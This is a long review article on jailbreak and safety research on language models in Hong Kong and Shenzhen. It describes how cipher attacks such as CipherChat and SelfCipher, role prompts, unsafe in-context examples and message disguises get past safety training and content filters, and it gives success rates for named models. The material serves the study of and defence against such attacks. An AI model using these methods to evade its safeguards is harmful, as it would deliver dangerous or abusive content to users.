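# Jailbreak and safety research on large language models at universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen

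## The universities, the research groups and the terms they use

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to give an answer its safety training should have made it refuse. ChatGPT users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022, and computer scientists quickly began studying them. Since 2023, researchers at five universities in Hong Kong and the neighbouring mainland Chinese city of Shenzhen have produced a good deal of widely used work on jailbreaks, including both attacks and defences. The attacks matter mainly because they reveal how safety training works. The Hong Kong universities are the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU). Those in Shenzhen are the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen) and the Southern University of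 Science and Technology (SUSTech).

### Models, refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model grammar, facts and many languages and notations. The model also learns any harmful material in the text. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a survey from Tsinghua University and HKUST's Guangzhou campus, that so much text inevitably contains some.

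Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples. Some examples teach it to follow instructions. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches it to decline harmful requests. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people consistently prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same comparisons without the second model.

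Neither method is designed to erase what the model learnt in pretraining. The model may still contain the recipe but has become unlikely to produce it when asked in the usual way. *Jailbreak Attacks and Evaluations for Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey for a doctoral examination at HKUST, therefore treats refusal as a behaviour that shifts with the wording of a request, the format around it and the conversation before it, not as a fixed limit on what the model can do. Many companies add a guardrail, a separate check on the model's input or output that blocks harmful content. An attack can therefore get past the safety training and still fail against the finished product.

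Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. A black-box attack uses only the chat interface, where the attacker sends text, reads the reply and perhaps tries again. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, so outsiders can mount one only against models whose developers have published them, such as Meta's Llama 2. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more probable, or retrain the model on harmful examples. Yi and colleagues describe experiments in which a few hundred or fewer of these examples undid most of the safety training. The two kinds of attack can overlap. Yi and colleagues also report that strings of text computed on open models worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, even though the researchers had no access to those models' weights.

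Huang separates what an attacker can see from what an attacker can change, which helps in comparing attacks that are all labelled black-box. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) assume that the attacker cannot change the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) put much of their attack in the system prompt. Neither team could see GPT-4's internals, but Yuan and colleagues had more control over the model than a member of the public using a chat window.

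The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer under that attack. In *SeqAR*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) put 50 harmful requests to each of several models and counted a success when the answer was both harmful and relevant to the request. The attack succeeded on 46 requests (92%) against a small version of Llama 2 and on 30 (60%) against GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old. The rate can change with the model, the attack, the list of requests or the judge, which is the person, classifier or model that decides whether an answer is harmful.

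Definitions also vary between papers. Yuan and colleagues report an "unsafety rate", the unsafe share of all answers, including unintelligible ones. By this measure, a model that cannot follow an encoded request looks as safe as one that understands the request and refuses. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report a validity rate, the share of answers that are natural and relevant to the request, whether safe or not. A low attack success rate can also mislead, because a chatbot that refused everything would score zero. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it may explain why a defence scores well when tested only on attacks.

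### Two explanations of why safety training fails

In 2023, Wei and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described two ways safety training can fail, to explain why a model would refuse a request in one form and answer it in another. Both Yuan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues start from this account.

Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for a failure in which a chatbot's aim of following instructions overrides its aim of being safe. The two aims can conflict because developers train the chatbot towards several goals at once. For example, suppose a chatbot has learnt to add "check with a pharmacist" whenever someone asks about taking two medicines together. A user asks such a question, without disguising it, and wants the reply in exactly five words. The chatbot has had a lot of practice at obeying requests about length, so it uses all five words for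 the answer and leaves out the advice.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training does not extend to. Suppose a developer uses only English examples to train a model to recommend consulting a pharmacist. If a user asks a medical question in Welsh, the model can answer competently because it learned Welsh in pretraining, but it leaves out the recommendation because it learned that habit only in English. If the missing habit is refusing harmful requests, users can exploit the same gap as a jailbreak.

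Wei and colleagues tested the account by using it to build attacks. They took 32 harmful requests from the sets that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models, added 317 generated by GPT-4, and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of spring 2023. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' sets. Controls make the result more persuasive. One attack dictated innocuous wording for the reply, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers when the researchers replaced that wording with a plain greeting. Another attack set rules for the reply, and it drew no forbidden answers when the rules were reversed.

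The controls show that particular instructions made the difference, which fits competing objectives well. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is more indirect. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered requests in a computer text encoding that it refused in plain English. Without access to the companies' data, they inferred that its safety training probably contained no text that unnatural. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair "a prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons safeguards fail remain insufficiently understood.

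If the hypothesis is right, making models bigger will not fix the problem. Competing objectives come from the training goals, so a larger model would inherit them. Mismatched generalisation may even get worse, because broader pretraining gives a model more abilities for safety training to miss. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. Yuan and colleagues soon reported such a pattern in tests with ciphers, where GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers than the weaker GPT-3.5 in almost every comparison.

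The two failures can also occur together. Yang and colleagues attribute the success of their role-play attack partly to competing objectives and partly to a crowded fictional context, which seems to distract the model from the user's aim. Wei and colleagues did not single out this second cause. When Yang's team also put the attack into code, which brings in mismatched generalisation, its success rate on GPT-4 rose from 60% to 84%.

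### Two systems side by side

Hong Kong and Shenzhen are a short train ride apart but have different legal systems. Under "one country, two systems", Hong Kong kept its common law after Britain returned the territory to China in 1997, and CUHK, HKUST and HKBU each operate under their own ordinance. SUSTech and CUHK-Shenzhen operate under mainland law, even though CUHK-Shenzhen carries the name of a Hong Kong university. Hong Kong's government funds its public universities through a grants committee, whose Research Grants Council (RGC) awards project grants. The Shenzhen city government founded SUSTech and pays for much of it, and mainland researchers compete for project grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. English is the main language of teaching and research in Hong Kong, although CUHK has always been bilingual. CUHK-Shenzhen also teaches largely in English, SUSTech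 uses both English and Chinese, and official business on the mainland is in Chinese. Despite these differences, researchers in both cities write their papers in English for the same international conferences, though several papers also test models in Chinese.

### The groups

Most of these researchers moved into AI safety from neighbouring fields, and their first questions about chatbots often came from those fields.

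- Michael Lyu's group at CUHK comes from software reliability. After work on testing content filters it built XSafety, which its authors present as the first multilingual safety benchmark for language models; the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on computational linguistics, lists it under 2024 on its page for a co-author, *Chang Chen*.
- Pinjia He's group at CUHK-Shenzhen, in the School of Data Science, works on the reliability of AI systems. Its signature paper is the study of ciphers by Yuan and colleagues.
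- Bo Han's group at HKBU, known as TMLR (for trustworthy machine learning and reasoning), comes from the study of how models learn from noisy data. It is best known for *DeepInception* (2023), an attack through nested fictional scenes that *JailbreakZoo* (2024), a survey of the field, cites.
- Yueqi Xie and her co-authors at HKUST and elsewhere are a set of collaborators more than a laboratory, and their field is machine learning. Their defence by "self-reminders" appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, cites it.
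- Shuai Wang's group at HKUST comes from software security. Huang, the author of the 2026 survey, is his student.
- Guanhua Chen at SUSTech works on natural language processing. His signature paper in this field is *SeqAR*, by Yang and colleagues.

Several researchers moved between these groups and nearby companies. Wenxuan Wang, the first author of XSafety, took his doctorate at CUHK under Lyu and worked closely with He in Shenzhen and with Zhaopeng Tu of Tencent AI Lab, the research arm of the Shenzhen internet company. Wang, Youliang Yuan and a third co-author were interns at the lab when they wrote the cipher paper. Yuan's personal page, *About Me*, listed him in November 2025 as still a doctoral student of He's and an intern at the social media company Xiaohongshu. His mentor there was Wenxiang Jiao, who had co-written the cipher paper while at Tencent.

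The professors are still at the same universities. Han is in HKBU's computer science department, where he leads an RGC project on trustworthy AI models. His *RGC Young Collaborative Research Grant* lists six papers from 2025 and 2026 under safety against adversarial prompts. Three of them are about unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, so the heading covers more than jailbreaks. After her work on self-reminders, Xie published GradSafe, a method for detecting jailbreaks, with Minghong Fang, Renjie Pi and Neil Gong in 2024, according to the references in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025).

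*SeqAR* is only partly a SUSTech paper. Two of its three joint first authors were at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, and the third was at the payments company Ant Group. Its SUSTech authors were Chen, one of three corresponding authors, and Xuetao Wei. Chen received his doctorate from the University of Hong Kong in 2022 and is an assistant professor in SUSTech's Department of Statistics and Data Science; SUSTech's *Faculty* page still listed him there in August 2026. Zeguan Xiao, one of the two Shanghai authors, was also a visiting student of Chen's at SUSTech from April 2023 to April 2026, according to Xiao's *CV*.

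SUSTech has the smallest output found so far among the five universities, but it is growing. The ACL Anthology's page for *Guanhua Chen* lists four papers from 2026 that bear on safety. Two concern unlearning. FinSafetyBench tests whether models refuse requests that break financial rules in English and Chinese, and found them easier to mislead in Chinese. The fourth, on which Wei is the last author, introduces DogBench, a set of 11,150 prompts built around dogwhistles, which are expressions that sound innocent but carry a hostile meaning for those who know them. Prompts with dogwhistles were about four times as likely to draw harmful output as the same prompts with openly toxic terms. This looks like another case of mismatched generalisation, here in ordinary English words and without any code. The models seem to have learnt to react to the offensive term more than to what the speaker means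 by it.

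## Software testing applied to content filters at CUHK

Michael Lyu's group at CUHK worked on content filters before it turned to chatbots. Social media companies use these filters to catch abuse, spam and pornography. The group tested them like any other software and faced an old problem in testing, the lack of an oracle. An oracle is the source of the right answer, which testers compare with a program's output. A payroll program has one because an accountant can work out any salary by hand. A social media filter mostly lacks one because nobody has written down the correct label for most of the messages it will process.

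### Testing without an answer key

One way to test without an oracle also came partly from Hong Kong. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), an HKUST technical report, gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A tester can therefore run the program in both directions. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester never learns the correct distance.

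Metamorphic testing checks software by changing an input in a way that should leave the correct output the same or change it predictably. The rule that links the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation. For example, suppose a filter labels "You have won a free holiday, call now to claim it" as spam. A tester rewords the message as "A free holiday is yours, ring today to collect it." This is still spam, so the label should not change. If *f* is the filter, *m* the message and *t* the rewording, the relation is *f*(*t*(*m*)) = *f*(*m*). If the filter lets the second message through, it has made a mistake on one of the two, and the tester has found it without a list of correct labels.

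Disagreement between the two outputs reveals a fault, but outputs that agree may both be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports about 560,000 of these tests on GPT-4 and two open models, using questions with known correct answers. In about 27% of the tests, the model satisfied the relation although its original answer was wrong. Metamorphic testing finds some faults with very little effort, but passing the tests is weak evidence that a program is correct.

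### Eleven ways to disguise a message

Wenxuan Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), with Pinjia He as corresponding author, applied the method to text filters in *MTTM*. To base their relations on how people actually get past filters, they began with a pilot study of 2,000 messages from Twitter, the Chinese shopping site Taobao, a British forum about text-message spam and a collection of Chinese abuse. Three annotators who read both English and Chinese judged 1,476 of the messages toxic, and thought that the writers had deliberately altered 121 of those to evade a filter.

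From the 121 messages the team derived eleven relations, each describing a way of altering a toxic message that should leave its toxic label unchanged. Six alter characters by replacing one with a lookalike, splitting one into parts, merging two into one, inserting extra ones, masking one with a symbol, or swapping neighbours. Four alter words by switching to another language, using a word that sounds the same, abbreviating, or putting a space inside a word. The last surrounds the toxic sentence with harmless ones. Words that sound the same were the most common, at 36% of the altered messages. Some of the other relations have little evidence behind them. The paper's percentages imply that merging characters is based on one message and adding harmless sentences on three.

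The team implemented the relations in English and Chinese, to cover one language with an alphabet and one without. The same relation can look different in each language. The Chinese character for "good" combines those for "woman" and "child", so a writer can split it into two ordinary characters that readers will put back together. Sound-alikes also depend on which kind of Chinese the reader speaks. The words for "nine" and "dog", for example, sound alike in Cantonese but not in Mandarin.

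Wang and colleagues tested three commercial filters, from Google, Baidu and Huawei, and two academic models. They submitted toxic messages to each filter, altered the ones it caught, and submitted those again. The error-finding rate is the share of altered messages that the filter then labelled harmless.

| System | Highest rate | Disguise and content | Lowest rate | Disguise and content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
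| Google | 83.9% | abbreviations, abuse | 8.3% | spaces inside words, pornography |
| Baidu | 52.2% | abbreviations, spam | 0% | inserted symbols, all types |
| Huawei | 82.5% | abbreviations, spam | 0% | spaces inside words, all types |
| Academic models | 91.2% | lookalike characters, abuse | 0% | harmless surroundings, spam |

The table leaves out merged characters, which fooled none of the systems. The paper's summary gives Baidu's highest rate as 51%, slightly below the figure in the detailed results.

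These rates measure only how often disguising a toxic message gets it past a filter. They exclude toxic messages that the filter missed in their plain form. Google's filter caught 168 of 537 unaltered pornographic messages, and Baidu's caught 280 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages. Even if some messages in the source collections were mislabelled, a filter with a low error-finding rate could still let through many toxic messages.

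The commercial filters did best against alterations their engineers had evidently expected. Baidu holds a patent on a method that strips out unusual symbols and converts fancy characters to normal ones before judging a text. Inserted symbols never fooled its filter, but inserted letters did in 12% to 49% of cases, depending on the type of content. Huawei's filter was fooled by inserted symbols in at most 2% of cases and by inserted letters in at least 49%. The team also wondered whether Baidu's poor results on spam were related to its advertising income, but had no evidence from inside the company.

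### What retraining repaired

Failed tests can also be used as training data. Wang and colleagues trained their own abuse detector on English tweets, found altered messages that fooled it, and added 300 of these to the training data with the label "toxic". Before retraining, the disguises fooled the detector between 12% and 81% of the time, depending on the type. Afterwards the highest rate was 5.9%, and the rate for lookalike characters fell from 71% to zero. Accuracy on the original test set fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

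This is a large gain from 300 examples, but the team tested the retrained detector on the same kinds of disguise it had just learnt, so the result does not show how it would handle a new one. Every added example was also toxic, so the detector could do well on this test by treating odd spelling as a sign of abuse. It might then flag harmless messages from people who spell badly. The accuracy figure does not rule this out, because the original test set did not consist of harmless messages in disguise. The team could not retrain the commercial filters, because the companies offer access only to the finished service.

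A later study of audio filters also checked for errors on harmless clips. In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained a voice filter on distorted clips, some toxic and some harmless. Error rates on toxic clips fell sharply, though not to the "nearly 0%" reported in the paper's summary. With boosted bass, 40% of insults still got through. Error rates on harmless clips rose slightly for some distortions, to 10% at most. Each combination of distortion and content had only about 20 clips, so a single clip often shifts a rate by five percentage points.

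By then Wang had moved to Renmin University of China, but Lyu and several others at CUHK were co-authors, as was Shuai Wang of HKUST. The team took fourteen relations from clips that users had altered and tried them on five commercial products. On average, the altered clips got past Nextdata's filter 17% of the time, AssemblyAI's 18%, Baidu's 35%, Gladia's 39% and Tencent's 51%. The products had very different weak points. One kind of distortion got past Baidu's filter on more than 97% of clips and Nextdata's on fewer than 4%. Most of these products appear to turn speech into text before judging it, so the speech recogniser, rather than the filter, may have caused some of the failures. The samples were again small, with between 33 and 99 clips for each product and type of content.

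### From filters to chatbots

The missing oracle is a bigger problem for chatbots than for filters. A filter has only a few possible outputs, while a question to a chatbot may have many good answers, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. Their survey covers 93 studies, and T. Y. Chen, who co-wrote the 1998 report, is one of its authors. They find that work applying metamorphic testing to language models began to speed up after the release of ChatGPT and grew fastest after 2024.

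*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) extended the CUHK group's tests from text to images. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), grouped six projects under correctness, non-toxicity and fairness.

The two projects on correctness build an oracle instead of using metamorphic relations. FactChecker searches large databases for facts that link two things, such as Paris being the capital of France, and turns them into questions with known answers. LogicAsker turns basic rules of logic into questions in ordinary language, and the rules determine the correct answers. Both found errors in models such as ChatGPT and Llama. Wang also showed that the generated questions could improve the models' accuracy. He had tried the same approach with test cases for filters.

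Wang's thesis pairs MTTM with XSafety under non-toxicity. The 2023 MTTM paper was about social media, but in the thesis Wang presents content filters as guardrails for language models. This is reasonable, since a guardrail also has to recognise harmful messages in disguise. However, the MTTM experiments involved no chatbot, and a company may use a different filter for its chatbot from the one it sells to websites.

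BiasAsker tests fairness by combining 841 social groups with 5,021 biased properties to generate questions, which Wang put to ten commercial systems and research models. In one comparison of age groups by social status, the answers favoured the young. Metamorphic testing suits fairness well, and Zheng and colleagues describe several studies that change only the demographic group in a question and check whether the answer changes. The sixth project, XCulturalBench, tests models with questions about holidays, songs, values and opinions in different languages. ChatGPT's answers in other languages were closer to English-speaking culture than to the culture of the language in use, even on public holidays. Wang attributes this to the predominance of English in the training data. For opinions, he could compare the model's answers with surveys of real people.

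### Whether the meaning survived

Every metamorphic test of a filter depends on the altered message still being toxic. If the alteration has made it harmless or unreadable, the filter is right to change its label and the "error" is a false alarm. Before MTTM, Huang, Zhang and colleagues in the CUHK group addressed this problem in *AEON* (2022), which presented a way to judge automatically generated test cases. MTTM cites their estimate that 44% of the test cases from leading methods were false alarms, with altered meaning or bad grammar.

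For MTTM, two people rated 1,100 altered sentences, 100 for each relation. They saw one sentence at a time in shuffled order, so they could not compare an altered sentence with its original. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.51 for whether the sentence was toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might write it, and the two raters agreed closely. The audio study used three raters and 2,000 pairs of clips, and averaged 4.91 for toxicity and 4.07 for realism. Both studies limited their relations to changes the researchers had seen users make, which gives some protection against unrealistic tests.

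These checks are better than most, but an average can hide a weak relation. Abbreviation is the most likely to be weak, and it produced the highest rates for all three commercial filters. In English, the program reduced key words to their first letters. Readers can expand "ASAP" because they have seen it often, but they may not understand an abbreviation that a program has just invented. Some of the 83.9% for Google may therefore be false alarms. The broader finding does not depend on abbreviation, because sound-alikes, which are easier to understand, also defeated Google's filter on 73% of abusive messages and Huawei's on 77%.

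Tests of language models also produce many false alarms. In the 2025 study of 560,000 tests, the researchers checked 967 apparent failures by hand and found that 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty alteration, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others occurred because a program comparing answers may fail to match two that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The MTTM team did not have this problem because a filter's labels are either the same or different.

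Failures are also harder to reproduce in chatbots, which may answer the same question differently each time. When the researchers ran each failed test ten times in total, 62% failed in most runs but only 28% failed in every run. Repeating tests does not separate real faults from false alarms, either. Tests with a garbled input failed all ten times in 46% of cases, compared with 21% for genuine faults, which makes sense because the input stays garbled in every run.

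Jailbreaks fit this scheme because a chatbot that refuses a harmful request should refuse the same request in disguise, and a jailbreak is a case where it does not. The cipher study by Yuan and colleagues takes disguise further than MTTM did, using messages that a person cannot read without decoding them. But the relation holds less reliably for requests than for spam, because added words can change the situation as well as the wording. A question about the lethal dose of a sedative may deserve a different answer if the person asking is a vet putting down a horse. Zheng and colleagues describe the general difficulty that a relation can be so strict that it raises false alarms or so loose that it misses real failures.

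Repairing a chatbot also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a failed test usually leads a programmer to a faulty piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that when a chatbot fails, the cause may lie among billions of parameters, shaped by data the tester has never seen. A tester without access to the model can add a guardrail or change the standing instructions. A developer can retrain the model on the failures, as the CUHK group did with its filters, but would then need to test it with harmless requests in the same disguises to check that it had not learnt to refuse anything that looks odd.

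## Ciphers and the limits of safety training

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced CipherChat, a method for holding whole conversations with chatbots in encoded text. They expected safety training to carry over poorly to these conversations, a problem called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data includes Morse code, simple ciphers and computer encodings, while safety training is mostly in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues had already seen one case of this problem in GPT-4. Yuan's group tested the idea across several codes, two languages and many kinds of harm.

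### How the experiment worked

Some of the codes were old ciphers, such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "CAT" becomes "FDW". Others were standards that computers use to store text, such as ASCII, which turns "CAT" into the numbers 67, 65 and 84. The system prompt gave the model the role of an expert in the code, explained the code, and showed three encoded examples of an assistant giving unsafe answers. The request followed, also in code. The model usually replied in code, and a simple program decoded the reply.

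The team took its requests from a safety benchmark for Chinese chatbots and removed those tied to Chinese places or culture. This left 199 requests in each of 11 domains, including crimes, privacy, insults and mental health. They translated the set into English and gave both versions to the June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

GPT-4 also judged the answers. Two annotators checked its verdicts on answers from the crimes domain and agreed with 96.3% of them on average, but with only 79.2% for GPT-3.5's answers in ASCII. The team did not report a similar check for the other ten domains.

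What counts as a failure depends on the domain. One request in the crimes domain asks about buying and selling counterfeit money online, and a chatbot should decline to help. A user in the mental health domain writes that life feels meaningless, and one in the physical harm domain asks whether long phone use damages eyesight. A chatbot should answer both, and it fails if the answer is cruel or mocking. The unsafe rates of nearly 100% that the paper's introduction highlights come from domains such as insults and mental health. They show that GPT-4 would copy the hostile tone of the examples, which is a different failure from giving out dangerous information. The crimes domain is closer to the usual idea of a jailbreak, and the paper covers it in the most detail.

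### Reading a code and refusing a request

To separate the models' ability to use each code from the safety of their answers, two people judged the validity of 50 answers per model and code in the crimes domain. GPT-4 gave valid answers 86% of the time in Morse and 94% in Caesar, while GPT-3.5 gave none in either. The table shows these validity rates beside the unsafe rates, which are shares of all 199 answers. A dash means there were too few valid answers for the team to give an unsafe rate.

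| Language and code | GPT-3.5 valid | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no code, unsafe examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| English, Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| English, Morse | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| English, Caesar | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| English, ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| English, SelfCipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |
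| Chinese, no code, unsafe examples | 100% | 5.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Chinese, UTF | 52% | 39.2% | 98% | 46.2% |
| Chinese, Unicode | 72% | 26.6% | 98% | 10.7% |
| Chinese, SelfCipher | 100% | 35.7% | 100% | 53.3% |

When the team asked in plain language with no examples, neither model gave an unsafe answer. Adding the unsafe examples in plain English raised GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers to only 1.0%, so the examples alone cannot explain its rates of 55.3% in Morse code and 73.4% in the Caesar cipher.

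Much of the effect still came from the unsafe examples. When the team replaced them with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate in ASCII fell from 68.3% to 2.0%. In Caesar it fell to 25.6% and in Morse to 39.7%. The Caesar and Morse figures are the paper's best evidence for mismatched generalisation, because the prompt no longer modelled bad behaviour and GPT-4 still answered many requests that it always refused in plain English. The role instruction mattered less for these two codes. With the unsafe examples restored and the role instruction removed, the rate was 52.8% in Caesar and 60.8% in Morse. The team did not report a run with harmless examples and no role instruction, so every figure reflects some pressure from the prompt.

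The team also gave the models 100 harmless tasks to measure their ability without refusals affecting the results. GPT-4 completed 98% of them correctly in ASCII and 84% in the Caesar cipher. GPT-3.5 completed 37% correctly in ASCII and gave no valid answers in Caesar.

GPT-4 seems to have learnt these codes in pretraining. A code the team invented by scrambling the alphabet at random did not work even with more than ten examples. The tests in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025), which measured how well models decoded harmless texts, support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the easy ciphers, ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but all the models struggled with the harder ones. They also did badly on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare in training text and makes a message nearly eight times as long in tokens. For these models, then, the risk was largest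 for codes that are common on the internet.

### Whether stronger models are less safe

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models generally give less safe responses in cipher. Their table allows five direct comparisons in the crimes domain, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave enough valid answers. GPT-4 had the higher unsafe rate in four. The exception was Chinese text in Unicode, where GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often.

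GPT-4's unsafe rate is higher partly because it understood more of the requests. Dividing each unsafe rate by the validity rate roughly estimates how often a model misbehaved when it understood. The result is about 78% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for GPT-4 in ASCII, 75% and 47% in Chinese UTF, and 37% and 11% in Unicode. By this measure, GPT-3.5 looks less safe than GPT-4 with all three real codes. The calculation is crude because the validity rates rest on 50 answers each and the judge may have counted some garbled answers as unsafe. The adjustment makes no difference to the two SelfCipher comparisons, where both models understood nearly everything and GPT-4 was clearly worse.

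The averages across all 11 domains support the authors' claim. In English ASCII, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 23.7%. In Chinese Unicode, the figures were 45.2% and 17.4%. If GPT-3.5 understood the codes about as well in the other domains as it did in the crimes domain, its weaker understanding cannot explain gaps this wide. However, many of the other domains measure cruelty and prejudice more than dangerous information. GPT-4 may have imitated the unsafe examples better because it understands instructions better, and the authors attribute its results partly to how closely it follows instructions.

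Results for other companies' models fit the claim less well. Anthropic's Claude 2 could read ASCII about as well as GPT-4, giving valid answers 96% of the time, but none of its answers was unsafe. Among Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the largest gave no unsafe answers under SelfCipher, while the middle-sized one gave 24% and the smallest 16%. The team suggested that a safety instruction in the online demonstration they used for the largest model may explain this. The ability to read codes makes this kind of failure possible, but the comparison between Claude 2 and GPT-4 suggests that whether it happens depends on how a company trains and deploys its model.

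### SelfCipher

SelfCipher uses ordinary English or Chinese for the instructions, examples, request and answer. The instructions falsely describe the conversation as being in a cipher, and the examples show unsafe answers. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of the English crime requests with SelfCipher, almost as many as with the Caesar cipher.

Yuan and colleagues proposed an explanation based on earlier research, which had suggested that some language models treat certain nonsense strings as meaningful, as if they had a secret language. They suggested that GPT-4 similarly has a "secret cipher", which the instructions bring out. As evidence, they reported that the unsafe rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0% when they changed only the mention of a cipher in the prompt, replacing it with "English". The same change in Chinese cut the rate from 53.3% to 9.6%. They also found that GPT-4 replied to strings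 of apparently random characters with similar strings under the SelfCipher prompt, whereas it normally declined to respond to them.

The strings are weak evidence of a secret cipher. The team did not show that the strings carried any meaning, and a model that continues text can produce a similar-looking string without having a code. A secret cipher would also serve little purpose in SelfCipher itself, where everything is already readable.

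A simpler explanation is that the pretence and the examples led the model to set aside its usual behaviour. The team's experiments support this. SelfCipher's rate on GPT-4 in English fell to 1.0% without the instructions, to 3.0% without the examples, and to 1.0% when the examples were harmless. Caesar kept a rate of 52.8% without the instructions and 25.6% with harmless examples. The two ciphers therefore reached similar rates for different reasons. Caesar exploits a form of text that safety training seems not to cover, while SelfCipher is closer to competing objectives, because the model receives a plainly harmful request and follows the instructions anyway.

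The change to "English" complicates the simpler explanation, because that version kept both the role and the unsafe examples and still failed. Evidently not every kind of role-play was enough, and the pretence seems to have needed to suggest that the exchange was outside ordinary language. In one illustration, GPT-4 also gave a harmful answer when the team replaced the cipher with a made-up word or a "fake language", but refused when they replaced it with "human language". This was a single request, but it is evidence against ciphers having a special role. The team suggested that safety training may be tied to natural language, so that telling a model it is using something else weakens the training. This idea explains the results without a hidden code.

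The paper's summary also overstates SelfCipher's results, at least in the crimes domain. It says that SelfCipher outperformed the existing human ciphers in almost all cases, but in that domain SelfCipher came top in only two of the four combinations of model and language. Caesar beat it on GPT-4 in English by 73.4% to 70.9%, or about five requests out of 199, and UTF beat it on GPT-3.5 in Chinese by 39.2% to 35.7%. One of its two wins, over ASCII on GPT-3.5 in English, was by one percentage point. It is still surprising that an attack with no encoding matched real ciphers.

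### Later models

The same group tested SelfCipher again in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), a paper mainly about a new way to train models to refuse. The attack success rate was 6.5% on GPT-4, 81.0% on ChatGPT and zero on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had trained for safety. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 had been more vulnerable than the less capable ChatGPT.

OpenAI may have repaired GPT-4, but the group had also changed the test. The 2024 paper used 200 questions from two other collections, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, and people scored the answers by hand. The rise on ChatGPT, from 38.2% for GPT-3.5 in the 2023 crimes test, is a reason to be cautious about comparing the two papers, since OpenAI is unlikely to have made the model so much less safe. The differences between the three models in 2024 are more reliable because the group used the same questions and scoring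 for all three.

A comparison of newer models also gives very uneven results. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. CipherChat's success rates were:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba) | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 15.5% |
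| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 68.0% |

CipherChat averaged about 27%, ranking eleventh among the 13 attacks. However, it was the second most successful attack against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though that model had the second-lowest average across all the attacks. General resistance to jailbreaks therefore did not guarantee resistance to ciphers. Xu's team suggests that o1-mini and other recent models do better partly because their developers train them to reason about safety rules before answering. That may explain o1-mini's 0.5% but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result.

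Some of the low rates may reflect poor understanding of the cipher. Xu and colleagues use seven measures of an attack, but none is a validity rate, so GPT-3.5's 9.5% could mean that it refused or that it could not follow the cipher. The 2023 results make the second explanation plausible. When the researchers made ten attempts at each of 12 questions on one model, only two other attacks varied more in success between attempts than CipherChat.

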